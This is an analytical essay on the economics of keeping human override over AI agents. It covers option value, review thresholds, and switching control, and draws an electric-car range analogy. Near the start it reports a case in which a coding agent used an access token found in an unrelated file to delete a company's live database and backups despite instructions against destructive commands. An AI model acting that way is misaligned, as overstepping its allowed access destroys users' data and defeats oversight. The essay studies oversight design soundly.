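# Will demand for human override keep AI deployments partly autonomous?

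## What does it mean to keep a human override?

In a human override, a person stops, changes, undoes or takes over what an automated system is doing. Override capability is the standing power and means to do so, whether or not anyone uses it. The idea is much older than AI. In 1893, the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026).

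AI agents have made human override more important. An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that uses tools to do things such as run code, send messages, make payments and change records. People and firms that hand work to agents may want to keep the ability to override them, even if they expect to use it rarely. Keeping it takes money, time and attention, so the question is economic as well as technical. Do buyers want it enough to hold back deployments in which nobody can step in?

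### A deleted database

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software where mistakes should not harm customers. When it hit a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It used an access token, a digital key, that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. The volume held both the live database and its backups, and deleting it took nine seconds.

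A person could have stepped in before the command ran, while it was running, or afterwards if the deletion had been reversible. The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, but nothing outside the model enforced them, and Railway's programming interface required no confirmation. Once the command was running, anyone watching would have had nine seconds to notice, understand and interrupt it. Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their projects by hand, gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the interface the agent used gave them none, as Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab acknowledged in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

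The host eventually recovered the data, as Crane confirmed on the Monday (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*). By then he had spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while renters turned up to collect cars.

A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the episode without anyone stepping in. Crane wrote that Railway offered no such tokens. Abdelwahab says they existed, but the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which one to pick. Either way, limits on what a system can access can prevent some of the same harm as an override, and a buyer can choose them instead.

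### The forms of override

With approval, a person decides before the system acts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes how several products use it. OpenAI's Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. Approval can prevent harm altogether, but the system has to wait for a human every time.

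Interruption lets the system run at its own speed until someone pauses, redirects or stops it. It depends on how closely that person is watching, and it fails when errors unfold too quickly for a human to catch, as they did at PocketOS.

People can also undo an agent's action afterwards, but not always fully. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how far someone can recover from them, and proposes a software gate that requires permission by default for three of the five. In its examples, deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it, and restoring an old copy of a file can wipe out a colleague's later work. Researchers have paid the problem little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and mechanisms for reversing outside effects such as a payment were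 rarer still. That count covers only research papers, and firms can move faster. On 1 May, a week after the PocketOS deletion, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a 48-hour undo for deletions made through its programming interface.

Remote assistance differs from interruption in that the system starts it. The system stops, a person elsewhere supplies an answer or a decision, and the system carries on. This works only if the system stops when it should. The PocketOS agent lacked a credential, which should have triggered a request for help, but it went looking for a key instead.

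Manual controls, such as a steering wheel or an engineer's own login, let a person do the job directly. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which deals with robots, lists takeover separately from the power to pause or stop. The distinction matters because taking over requires someone who still knows how to do the work, while stopping a machine requires only a button.

The most basic form of human override is a shutdown switch. The EU's AI Act requires a "stop" button or similar procedure for high-risk systems. But Perez points out that an abrupt stop in a chemical plant can cause the release that operators want to prevent, and that stopping an agent in one place may leave its activity running elsewhere. A switch also works only if the system does not resist it, a disposition AI researchers call corrigibility.

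### Who holds an override, and who uses it

At least four parties can hold an override of an AI system: the user, the organisation that deploys it, the vendor that supplies it, and a regulator or court. A bank clerk might be able to pause an agent that only the bank's technology department can switch off. The Singapore Consensus concludes that no single actor controls the whole stack of models, tools and cloud services that agents run on.

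These holders want different things. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone; full access returned on 1 July. The government's override caused an outage for any firm whose work ran on those models. A regulator's power to stop a system is therefore a poor substitute for the user's own, and may even give users more reason to want one.

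People can also have an override and fail to use it. Perez describes a man who was trapped at the foot of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button beside them that anyone was allowed to press, before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what a person needs besides access and permission: the skill and willingness to intervene, a correct picture of the situation, coordination with others who share the duty, and an intervention that fits the problem.

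This also happens in offices, where it is less obvious. Tony Bader's *The autonomy paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) describes a recruiter who approves a shortlist after the system has ranked the candidates. She has the final say, but disagreeing takes extra work and the deadline is close.

Perez also roughly estimates how often people leave an override unused. He had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and settled their disagreements under rules fixed in advance. In 972 incidents nothing stopped the system. In 340 of those, someone had a stop available and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but missing, more often because legal authority was lacking than because the technology was. For autonomous systems, however, the technology was lacking in 30 of 35 cases. Unused overrides look common even allowing for two weaknesses in the data. The source catalogues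 things that went wrong, so it seldom includes quiet, successful stops, and the two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible only about 60 per cent of the time.

An unused override can also be very valuable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", which does not require approving every action. Economists call the value of such a position option value, the added value of being able to choose later, after learning more, rather than committing now. A company that lets an agent run but keeps the power to pause it can watch for a month and then decide how much to trust it. The power to pause is valuable even if the company never uses it that month, but not if the company learns of trouble too late to act. That is why a pause button would have been worth far less to PocketOS than an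 undo.

Counting interventions is therefore a bad way to measure demand for human override, since someone who never interrupts her agent may have bought it only because she could interrupt it.

### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers have graded autonomy for decades, starting with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea machines, according to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for AI agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Three degrees are enough for the question of override, and they differ in the person's role while the system runs.

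| Deployment | The person's place | Example: an agent with access to a live database | Closest roles in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised operation | Approves or watches actions as they happen | An engineer reads each command before it runs | Operator, collaborator |
| Partly autonomous | Stands ready to step in while the system runs | The agent works alone; an engineer on call gets alerts and can pause it | Consultant, approver |
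| Fully autonomous | Nobody stands ready to step in | The agent works overnight; the team reads the log in the morning | Observer |

The match with the five roles is loose, especially in the bottom row. Feng and colleagues' observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The deployment is still partly autonomous, though only just, if a firm pays someone to stay by that switch, and fully autonomous if nobody is on duty. An undo button does not change the classification, since people can press it long after the run has ended.

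A simple script that runs every night with nobody on call is a fully autonomous deployment. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which may be true of agents that could manage without people altogether, but a fully autonomous deployment requires much less. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a narrow task. Buyers' wishes about override can therefore affect how autonomous an agent is.

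### Three claims that can fail separately

The hypothesis that demand for override will keep AI partly autonomous contains three claims: people value being able to override AI, they will accept the disadvantages of keeping that ability, and their willingness to do so keeps deployments partly autonomous.

The claim about value is the easiest to believe. After a deletion like the one at PocketOS, almost anyone would ask for a confirmation step. The claim could still turn out false if people lose interest in an override once a system has a good record, or if they only ever wanted fewer mistakes.

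Willingness to pay is a stronger test of demand than asking for a feature. It is the most a buyer would give up to get something, whether in money, speed or convenience. For an override, it has to be weighed against the standby cost of keeping the override ready, which includes staff, attention, delay, equipment, and practice for the people who may have to take over. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can be expensive for those who deploy agents and can undermine the agents' main selling point, which is that they work on their own. A firm that gets an agent to save its engineers' time loses part of that saving if an engineer has to watch it. Many buyers could value an override and still decide it is not worth the standby cost. Some might pay more than the expected losses justify because they like to decide for themselves.

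If customers do pay for human override, deployments will stay partly autonomous only if the money buys a person who stands ready while the system runs, and it may buy something else. The aftermath at PocketOS includes examples of both. Crane wanted destructive operations to require a confirmation that no agent could complete by itself, which would put a person back into the run. Railway's own agent stages destructive changes for the user to review before they take effect. But the change Railway made to its interface was the 48-hour undo, a real override capability that also makes it safer to let agents work with nobody watching. Customers who demand protection from a runaway agent could get it from undo windows, separate backups or narrower tokens, so full autonomy could spread even with their demand fully met.

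How strong the hypothesis is depends on what "human override" means. On a weak reading, override survives as long as someone can stop the system. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 meets that standard, and so does an off-switch in an empty control room. On a strong reading, people must keep taking part in the work by approving, correcting, answering questions and sometimes taking over. Partly autonomous deployments cover much of the range between these readings. One operator may check on a hundred agents and intervene with one of them a week, while an analyst elsewhere answers her agent's questions all afternoon. Buyers' insistence on an off-switch is evidence only for the weak reading, because the strong one also requires them to keep paying for people's time.

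## When is an override worth its cost?

An override costs money every day but saves money only when something goes wrong. Economists have studied this kind of purchase since the 1960s, when they began to ask what a park is worth to people who may never visit it.

### Option value, from parks to factories

Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, imagined a privately owned park with giant sequoias that could not cover its costs even if the owner charged every visitor the most that visitor would pay. The usual advice would be to close the park. But people who might want to visit one day would pay something now to keep that option, if the owner could charge them. Weisbrod argued that society should count what they would pay, and he thought the same of hospitals and city transit.

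Weisbrod expected this "option demand" to matter most when people buy something rarely and unpredictably and restarting production is very expensive. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, add that it must have no good substitute. An override of a reliable AI system fits Weisbrod's conditions well, since a firm seldom needs it, cannot predict when it will, and would struggle to reassemble a team that knows the work. It fits the substitute condition less well, because undo windows and narrow permissions can often do the same job.

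Weisbrod's kind of option value depends on how much people dislike risk and can even be negative, as Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, made a stronger argument that holds even for someone who does not mind risk. Someone must decide whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. Development is irreversible, and nobody yet knows what the land will be worth in its natural state. If she preserves it now, she can choose again once she knows more. Choosing with more information can never do worse on average than choosing beforehand, so preservation has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

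Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business investment, most fully in a 1994 book. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives a small example. A factory costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10 per cent interest, building now is worth $300 after costs, so the textbook rule is to build. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. A firm that builds today gives up its option to wait and loses $86 in expected value.

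Dropping an override for good is a similar investment, because the firm lowers its running costs but can no longer change its mind. Fisher points out that the right to postpone is valuable only because the firm expects to learn something in the meantime, and that it benefits from learning only because it can still act on what it learns. A detailed log is therefore worth little to someone who cannot stop the system.

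### What one review is worth

The simplest case is a single action by a system whose failure rate everyone knows. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, L the loss if it is, and B the benefit if it isn't. If nobody checks the action, its expected value is (1 − p)·B − p·L.

Now put a person in a position to stop it. She catches a harmful action in time with probability d, but she also stops a good one by mistake with probability f, and keeping her there costs c per action. The average becomes (1 − p)·(1 − f)·B − p·(1 − d)·L − c. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the value of the override on each action:

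**p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·B − c**

The net value of an override is the harm it prevents, minus the good work lost, minus the cost of keeping it on standby. Engineers have long compared people with machines in this way. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses the rates of misses and false alarms, their costs, and the prior probability of a failure to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for faults.

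Suppose an agent updates customer accounts. One action in 500 is harmful (p = 0.2%), and each harmful action costs $5,000. A reviewer catches 60% of the harmful actions but wrongly stops 1% of the good ones, which are worth $20 each. Review costs $2 an action, or about two minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how quickly the answer can change.

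| Override | Harm prevented | Good work lost | Standby cost | Net value per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review, p = 0.2% | $6.00 | $0.20 | $2.00 | +$3.80 |
| Review, p = 0.02% | $0.60 | $0.20 | $2.00 | −$1.60 |
| Standing interrupt that catches 25%, p = 0.02% | $0.25 | $0.20 | $0.05 | about $0 |

When the agent becomes ten times more reliable, reviewing every action is no longer worth the cost. A cheaper override may still be. The same engineer, on call for agents that take 1,200 actions an hour, costs five cents an action. She cannot read every action, but she only has to catch about a quarter of the harmful ones to be worth her wages. That assumes she wrongly stops one good action in a hundred, and those mistakes make up most of the cost she has to offset. If she wrongly stopped only one in a thousand, catching 7 per cent of the harmful actions would be enough.

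With these costs, review is worthwhile if more than about one action in 1,360 is harmful. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the simpler rule that forecasters use, which is to review whenever the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss it prevents. That rule would put the threshold at one in 2,500, but it assumes the reviewer never makes mistakes. Accounting for her mistakes nearly doubles the threshold.

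The reviewer's mistakes can make review a bad idea even when it is free. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for checking data that software has read from documents, and accounts for the errors that remain after a person checks. If the software alone makes fewer errors than would remain after review, review raises the expected loss at any price. In the account example, free review would start to lose money once fewer than about one action in 15,000 was harmful, because the reviewer would then mistakenly stop good work worth more than the harm she prevented.

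The catch rate is the least certain number here, and the easiest for a firm to assume without checking. *READY or Not* (2026) tested how much this assumption matters for 496 policies that decide which of an agent's cases go to a person. When the assumed success rate of human review fell from 90 to 80 per cent, the average share of cases sent for review rose by 23 percentage points. At the lower rate, 311 policies sent every case to a person, so in effect they did not deploy the agent. The case for an override therefore depends heavily on measured catch rates for rare errors.

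The cost of checking also varies widely between jobs. *The Checking Problem* (2026) contrasts two kinds of work in regulated firms. Checking a figure that software has copied from a form is much cheaper than finding it, so the software pays for itself even if a person checks everything. Checking a judgement can take nearly as long as making it. Review may then prevent enough harm to justify its cost but leave the firm little reason to use the agent.

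A firm can review only the riskier actions. Suppose that in the more reliable version of the account agent, deletions make up 5 per cent of actions but nine-tenths of the harmful ones. About one deletion in 280 is then harmful, and reviewing a deletion is worth about $8.60, although reviewing an average action loses $1.60. The firm would do best to review deletions and let the other actions run without review. *Financial Document Recognition* similarly concludes that no single threshold suits document fields whose errors have different consequences.

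The formula omits the control premium, the amount people give up to make a decision themselves beyond what they gain by making it. It also assumes that the system stops when someone tells it to. That is uncertain in the off-switch game, a model of whether a machine would let a person turn it off.

### Removing an override for good

The analysis so far has assumed that the failure rate is known. In practice, a firm that considers dropping an override does not know how good the system is, and its decision may be hard to reverse. Keeping the override can therefore have option value.

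Suppose dropping the override saves a firm $10,000 in each of two periods. There is a 20 per cent chance that the system is bad, and running a bad system without an override costs $80,000 in the second period. The firm learns at the end of the first period whether the system is bad.

| Plan | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the override now, for good | 10 | 10 − 0.2 × 80 = −6 | 4 |
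| Never remove it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep it for one period, then remove it if the system is good | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Suspend it now, restore it if the system is bad | 10 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 18 |

If the firm compared only the first two rows, it would remove the override, since 4 is better than 0. Waiting is worth twice as much as removing it now, because the firm then avoids the bad case. Immediate removal would be better only if the chance of a bad system were below one in seven.

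Economists disagree about how much of this to call option value. Fisher held that the measure he developed with Arrow was the same as Dixit and Pindyck's. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that the two can differ, as they do here. Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of waiting and learning (8) minus the value of waiting and learning nothing (0), which is 8. Dixit and Pindyck's is the value of the best plan when the firm can wait (8) minus the value of the best plan when it has to decide now or never (4), which is 4. A firm deciding how much to pay for the right to postpone should use the second figure.

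The last row is the most attractive, but it depends on the firm being able to bring the override back. The table assumes that restoring it costs nothing. Each 10 of restoration cost lowers the plan's value by 2, because the firm has a one in five chance of needing to restore the override. Suspension beats keeping the override as long as restoring it costs less than 50. Above 70, restoring it would cost more than keeping the bad system, so suspension is the same as permanent removal. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that irreversibility is a matter of degree, since a felled forest may grow back, though with different ecological features. A firm can likewise rehire people for a control room, but the new staff may never have done the work by hand. Dismissing everyone who could answer an approval prompt is therefore closer to removal than turning off the prompt, which is a suspension.

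All of this depends on the assumptions that we learn the truth for certain in the first period, that we learn it with or without the override, and that a bad system does no damage until the second period. If we might not learn the truth while waiting, the chance of learning it would have to be greater than one in two for waiting to beat immediate removal.

The harder case is a fault that shows up only when nobody is checking. A reviewer who corrects small mistakes every day may never see what those mistakes would have become. The firm then learns nothing by waiting, so waiting is worth 0 rather than 8. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes this argument about AI in general. It responds to *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), which found that society should adopt a risky technology gradually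 while it learns about the dangers. Gans replies that this finding assumes the learning happens with time alone. If harms appear only through use, and society can reverse the adoption, faster adoption is often better, even when it is likely to lose money at first.

The example matches Gans's case if a bad system also does its damage of 80 in the first period and the firm learns nothing unless it suspends the override. Suspending it then has an expected loss of 6 in the first period but provides information worth 8 in the second, for a net gain of 2. Removing the override permanently would lose 12. A firm can therefore have good reason to run a system without an override for a while, if it can survive the trial and restore the override afterward. It may not learn much from a small trial. In Gans's model, a trial on a tenth of the work reveals a harmful system only one time in ten.

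A firm can also call an arrangement an option when it isn't one. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models whether companies should adopt AI now, wait, or run a pilot, repeats an older warning from management research that a real option requires a credible right, a limited downside and a meaningful later decision. A firm that plans to "review the need for human approval next year" has an option only if someone will have the evidence and authority to bring approval back.

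### What raises the value, and what lowers it

Higher stakes are the simplest reason to keep an override. Reviewing the more reliable account agent loses money when a mistake costs $5,000, but it would save money if a mistake cost more than about $18,300. If firms respond to greater reliability by giving agents more important work, an override may still be worth its cost.

An override is worth more when an action is irreversible, because nobody can repair the loss afterward, but only if it comes before the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that when an agent asks after it has already done something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for confirmation before high-impact actions, undo where technically possible, and limits on automation that the deployer can adjust. It also suggests that the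 software work out which steps depend on the one awaiting approval and continue with the others, so that a slow answer doesn't hold up the whole job.

A firm may want an override most in new settings, where it may also be least likely to work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build agents for flexible use, so nobody can list all their possible failures before deployment. A firm in a new setting is less sure of p and has more to learn, which are both reasons to keep an override. But the reviewer has no experience with new kinds of failure, and *Regulating AI Agents* warns that shutdown switches and rollbacks will often not work in novel situations.

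An override is worth less once the firm has evidence that the agent is reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends that developers relax approval requirements as agents show they perform well, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,360 of the account agent's actions was harmful, the firm would need a run of about 4,100 actions without a harmful one, and would have to be sure that it had noticed every failure. An agent might complete that many in an afternoon, but if they were all of one kind, the firm would learn little about how the agent handles unusual cases.

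Speed makes interruption less effective, as at PocketOS, and approval more burdensome, since a wait of a few minutes is long for a job that takes seconds. When agents produce more requests than people can handle, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slowing the system down, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers, all of which raise the standby cost. It also recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules, so that people review only actions that are irreversible, novel or high-impact, or where the system's confidence is low.

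Being able to undo a change reduces the need for other overrides. If a reliable undo cut the loss from a harmful account change from $5,000 to $500, reviewing each change would cost an average of $1.60 more than it saved, even at the original failure rate. That is the same net loss as when failures become ten times rarer but each still costs $5,000.

Insurance is less straightforward, because it pays for the loss without preventing it. At the higher failure rate, an insurer that only covered its costs would charge $10 an action without review and $4 with it. The $6 discount equals the harm that review prevents, so the firm would have the same reason to review as before. If the insurer charged everyone the same, the firm would save money by dropping the reviewer and leaving the insurer to pay. Whether insurance weakens demand for override therefore depends on whether insurers can tell which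 firms have a working one. Protection against risk also doesn't remove the benefit of waiting. Pindyck's widget maker would do better to wait a year even if it hedged against the change in price.

### When one error leads to another

Agents' mistakes are often connected, because an agent that misreads a file will base its next steps on the misreading. The per-action formula doesn't account for this, since it treats each mistake as separate.

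*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accounts for the spread of errors by assuming that the expected harm from an unreviewed action rises with the share of other actions that nobody reviews. Take the more reliable account agent, with an expected harm of $1 an action, and suppose that a $2 review prevents all of it. If errors did not spread, the firm should review nothing. But suppose they spread enough to double the harm when nobody reviews anything. Reviewing everything and reviewing nothing then both cost $2 an action, while reviewing half costs $1.75. So partial review can be the cheapest choice even when an average review costs more than the harm it prevents. In the book's own examples, a low-stakes agent should take 78 per cent of its actions without review, and a medium-stakes one only 8 per cent.

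A supervisor can do better than reviewing a fixed share of actions by watching the work and stepping in when it goes badly. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze et al., 2026) models that decision. A project runs either in human mode, where a person directs the work with AI help and chooses how carefully to check it, or in AI mode, where the AI works alone with a small automatic safeguard. Each incident, such as a false claim about the project or an invalid command, makes further incidents more likely for a while, and human checking weakens this effect. The supervisor decides how urgently to take over or hand back control, given the costs of human time, checking, handoffs and unstable results.

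There is some evidence that incidents cluster. Yan and colleagues studied records of coding agents on GitHub and found that a statistical model predicted errors better when it included recent ones. But they call the analysis exploratory, and the test sessions contained only 52 incidents.

They then trained a switching policy in simulation and compared it with leaving the AI or the human in charge throughout. The scores have no natural unit, but higher is better. Starting in AI mode, the policy scored 4.519 more than the AI alone. Starting in human mode, it scored 1.351 more than the human alone. Those gains were about 93 and 75 per cent of the gains from an approximate benchmark with full information. The first gain is the model's closest measure of an override's value, although the model makes no separate deduction for the person who watches while the AI works.

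A version of the switching policy that started in human mode and lacked the detailed memory of past incidents did worse than leaving the human in charge the whole time. The power to take over is worth having only if the person uses it at roughly the right moments.

The results come from an artificial environment in which the paper sets how well checking works. The paper also assumes that the supervisor learns of incidents promptly and that checking makes incidents rarer but not milder. The supervisor sets only the rate at which control changes hands, so a takeover comes after a random delay. The paper acknowledges that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which it does not model. The nine-second deletion at PocketOS would be such an incident.

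In the simulation, the amount of human control depended heavily on how contagious incidents were. When the project started in AI mode, the human was in charge 0.9 per cent of the time if incidents were half as contagious as in the main case, 46.4 per cent in the main case, and 73.6 per cent if they were 50 per cent more contagious. Cost mattered about as much. As the fixed cost of human operation rose from 25 per cent below normal to 25 per cent above, the human's share fell from 76.0 to 13.7 per cent. Higher handoff fees made the project more likely to stay in its starting mode, so human time fell when the AI had begun the work and rose when the human had. If real handoffs are expensive, two firms with the same system and the same costs could end up with very different amounts of human control because only one of them started with a person in charge.

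## Do buyers pay for rare cases they seldom meet?

People who keep an override of an AI system pay for something they expect to use rarely. Electric car buyers do much the same when they pay for range, the distance a car can travel on one charge. Drivers use an average of 12.6 per cent of their car's range, according to data from the firm Recurrent reported in *You Need Way Less Range Than You Think* (Levin, 2025), yet buyers ask for 250, 300 or even 400 miles. Range is only an analogy for override, because it gives a driver capability rather than control. But millions of car sales show how much people pay for it and how that amount changes as cars improve.

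### What range is worth to buyers

Fridstrøm and Østli (2022), in *The Revealed Preference for Battery Electric Vehicle Range*, used data on 2.18 million new cars sold in Norway between January 2003 and May 2019 to estimate how much buyers value range. Their nested logit model predicts each car's market share from its price, range, size and other features, and lets buyers switch more readily between two cars of the same make than between makes. If extra range raises a car's share as much as a €1,000 price cut would, buyers value that range at €1,000.

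Fridstrøm and Østli tried a family of curves for how the value of an extra kilometre of range depends on r, the range a car already has. In the curve that fitted best, that value is proportional to 1/r^1.5, so doubling the range cuts it by about 65 per cent. An extra 100 km is worth about €24,200 on a car that can travel 150 km and about €5,140 on one that can travel 500 km. The same formula gives about €10,200 for a car that starts at 300 km.

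Much of the €24,200 is probably not a payment for rare cases, since a car with a range of 150 km can fall short on an ordinary day out. The €5,140 that Norwegian buyers were willing to pay for another 100 km is better evidence, because someone whose car already goes 500 km will need the extra range only occasionally.

These figures may be too high. Popular cars often have qualities that raise their price but are missing from the data, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Fridstrøm and Østli tried to limit this by using list prices and controlling for many features, but the features they name do not include acceleration, which some buyers may have been paying for too. They also warn that Norway has high incomes, cheap electricity and many homes with a garage or driveway.

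American buyers seem to value range less than Norwegian buyers. In *Driving Electric Vehicle Adoption*, Forsythe, Gillingham and colleagues (2023) asked 734 car buyers and 862 buyers of sport-utility vehicles (SUVs) to choose one vehicle from each of fifteen sets of three. On average, car buyers would pay $5,080 for an extra 100 miles and SUV buyers $7,040. The car buyers' figure is about $32 per kilometre, roughly half the Norwegian curve's value at 500 km. The choices were hypothetical, and the model assigns every mile the same value, so it cannot show whether the last miles are worth less than the first.

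Forsythe and colleagues also compared their results with a similar experiment from 2012–13. They found no significant change in how much buyers valued range, although the earlier sample was too small to rule out a modest one. But the cars had improved by the later study, and buyers valued most electric models with 300 or more miles of range at least as highly as the petrol versions. Demand for range can therefore become less of an obstacle to a product even if buyers' tastes stay the same.

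In *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China*, Hao and Li (2026) analysed sales in 79 Chinese cities from 2015 to 2024. Buyers valued range highly everywhere, but less in denser cities, which Hao and Li attribute to shorter drives and easier charging.

### How much range drivers need

Some of the demand for long battery range comes from mistakes. For *Overcoming psychological barriers to electric vehicle adoption*, Mario Herberz, Tobias Brosch and colleagues at the University of Geneva asked representative samples of car owners in the United States and Germany about their driving, and calculated what share of each owner's trips various battery ranges would cover. The owners underestimated this share by about 30 per cent on average. Those who underestimated it most were the least inclined to buy an electric car and wanted the largest batteries.

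The team then ran an online experiment in each country. Owners said how much they would pay for several electric cars and how much they worried about running out of charge. The control group saw only each car's range. The other group also saw what share of their own trips that range would cover, for instance more than 90 per cent for 120 miles. This greatly reduced their worry and increased what they would pay. According to the University of Geneva's *How a cognitive bias is blocking the rise of electric cars*, the research involved more than 2,000 drivers, and a range beyond 300 km would let them complete very few extra trips.

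But the share of trips is a poor measure of rare needs. Someone who makes 1,000 trips a year and can complete 99 per cent of them still has ten that she can't. *Influence of Battery Energy, Charging Power, and Charging Locations upon EVs' Ability to Meet Trip Needs* (Kempton and colleagues, 2023) therefore also counts the days on which a driver would have to change plans. It uses records from 333 petrol cars, which cover one to three years of driving, according to the University of Delaware's *UD-led study may help dispel 'range anxiety' of drivers considering an EV* (2023). Inside Climate News' *Why It's Time to Officially Get Over Your EV Range Anxiety* reports that about 38 per cent of the drivers could have made every trip in a year in an electric car with a range of 143 miles, if they charged wherever they parked and a charger was available. The other 62 per cent would have had to change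 plans at least once.

Buyers may still find it cheaper to deal with a rare case in some other way. Lin (2014), in *Optimizing and Diversifying Electric Vehicle Driving Range for U.S. Drivers*, looked for the range that would minimise the combined cost of the battery, electricity and the inconvenience of limited range for 36,664 American drivers. He concluded that ranges below 100 miles were likely to be more popular for a long time. Most people rarely drive further in a day, and they could rent or borrow another car when they did. BMW offered to lend buyers of its electric i3 a petrol car for long trips, according to Inside Science's *How Much Range Do Electric Cars Need?* (2014).

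Other researchers doubted that buyers would behave this way. Jonn Axsen told Inside Science that people do not choose cars by calculating their daily mileage. Ricardo Daziano thought that one 500-mile beach trip a year could put someone off an electric car that suited them the rest of the time.

Lin's prediction about popularity turned out to be wrong. In a survey by CDK Global (2026), which sells software to car dealers, only 23 per cent of electric-car shoppers were comfortable with less than 250 miles. But this doesn't prove that buyers ignored the cost, because long range also became much cheaper. When batteries cost $400 to $600 per kilowatt-hour (kWh), Lin said that short ranges would make sense for most buyers until the cost fell below $100. Battery packs had fallen to $115 per kWh by 2024, according to Hao and Li, and to 620 yuan, or roughly $90, in China by mid-2026, according to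 Gasgoo's *Xiaomi and Volkswagen Bet on Range Extenders as the Hype Cools*.

### Buying range or renting a car

Suppose a driver who makes three long trips a year is choosing between a car that goes 300 km and one that goes 500 km. With the shorter-range car, she could rent a petrol car for $300 a trip, or stop to charge on the way there and back for $40 a trip, including the value of an hour's wait. She keeps the car for eight years, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but the battery costs are realistic. At the average consumption in Hao and Li's data, the extra 200 km needs about 28.6 kWh of battery.

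| How she covers the long trips | Cost over eight years, in today's money |
|---|---|
| Buys the extra range, at $500 per kWh (about 2014) | $14,300 |
| Buys the extra range, at $115 per kWh (2024) | $3,300 |
| Rents a car for each trip | $5,800 |
| Stops to charge | $800 |

At 2014 prices she should rent, because the bigger battery is worth buying only if she makes at least eight long trips a year. At 2024 prices two trips a year are enough, assuming she pays only what the battery costs the carmaker. If the carmaker charges her more than about $200 per kWh, renting is cheaper again.

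If her route has fast chargers, stopping to charge is by far the cheapest choice. The ICCT, a transport research organisation, has modelled this as an alternative to a large battery, though it cautions that fast charging costs more than slow charging. Buyers treat fast charging as a partial substitute for range. In an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, car buyers would pay $4,270 for the ability to charge fast, about as much as for an extra 84 miles of range.

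At Forsythe and colleagues' averages, the extra 200 km is worth about $6,300 to a car buyer and $8,700 to an SUV buyer, which is $500 and $2,900 more than the rental bill. If they would otherwise stop and charge, the gap rises to about $5,500 and $8,000. The Norwegian curve gives about €17,100 for the same increase, around three times the rental bill. Some of the gap may reflect greater need, since an average buyer may take more than three long trips a year.

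Some of the rest of the premium may reflect the hassle of renting. A driver who rents has to book the car, collect it and move the child seats, often on the same holiday weekend as everyone else. She may also be unsure of her plans, and can't book a car for a trip she doesn't yet know she will make. Weisbrod described this kind of option demand for parks and hospitals. Or she may misjudge how often she needs the range, as many of the Geneva team's drivers did. Easier rentals would reduce the premium if the cause is hassle, and better information would reduce it if the cause is misjudgement. Neither would do much for someone who worries about having to drive to a distant hospital in the middle of the night.

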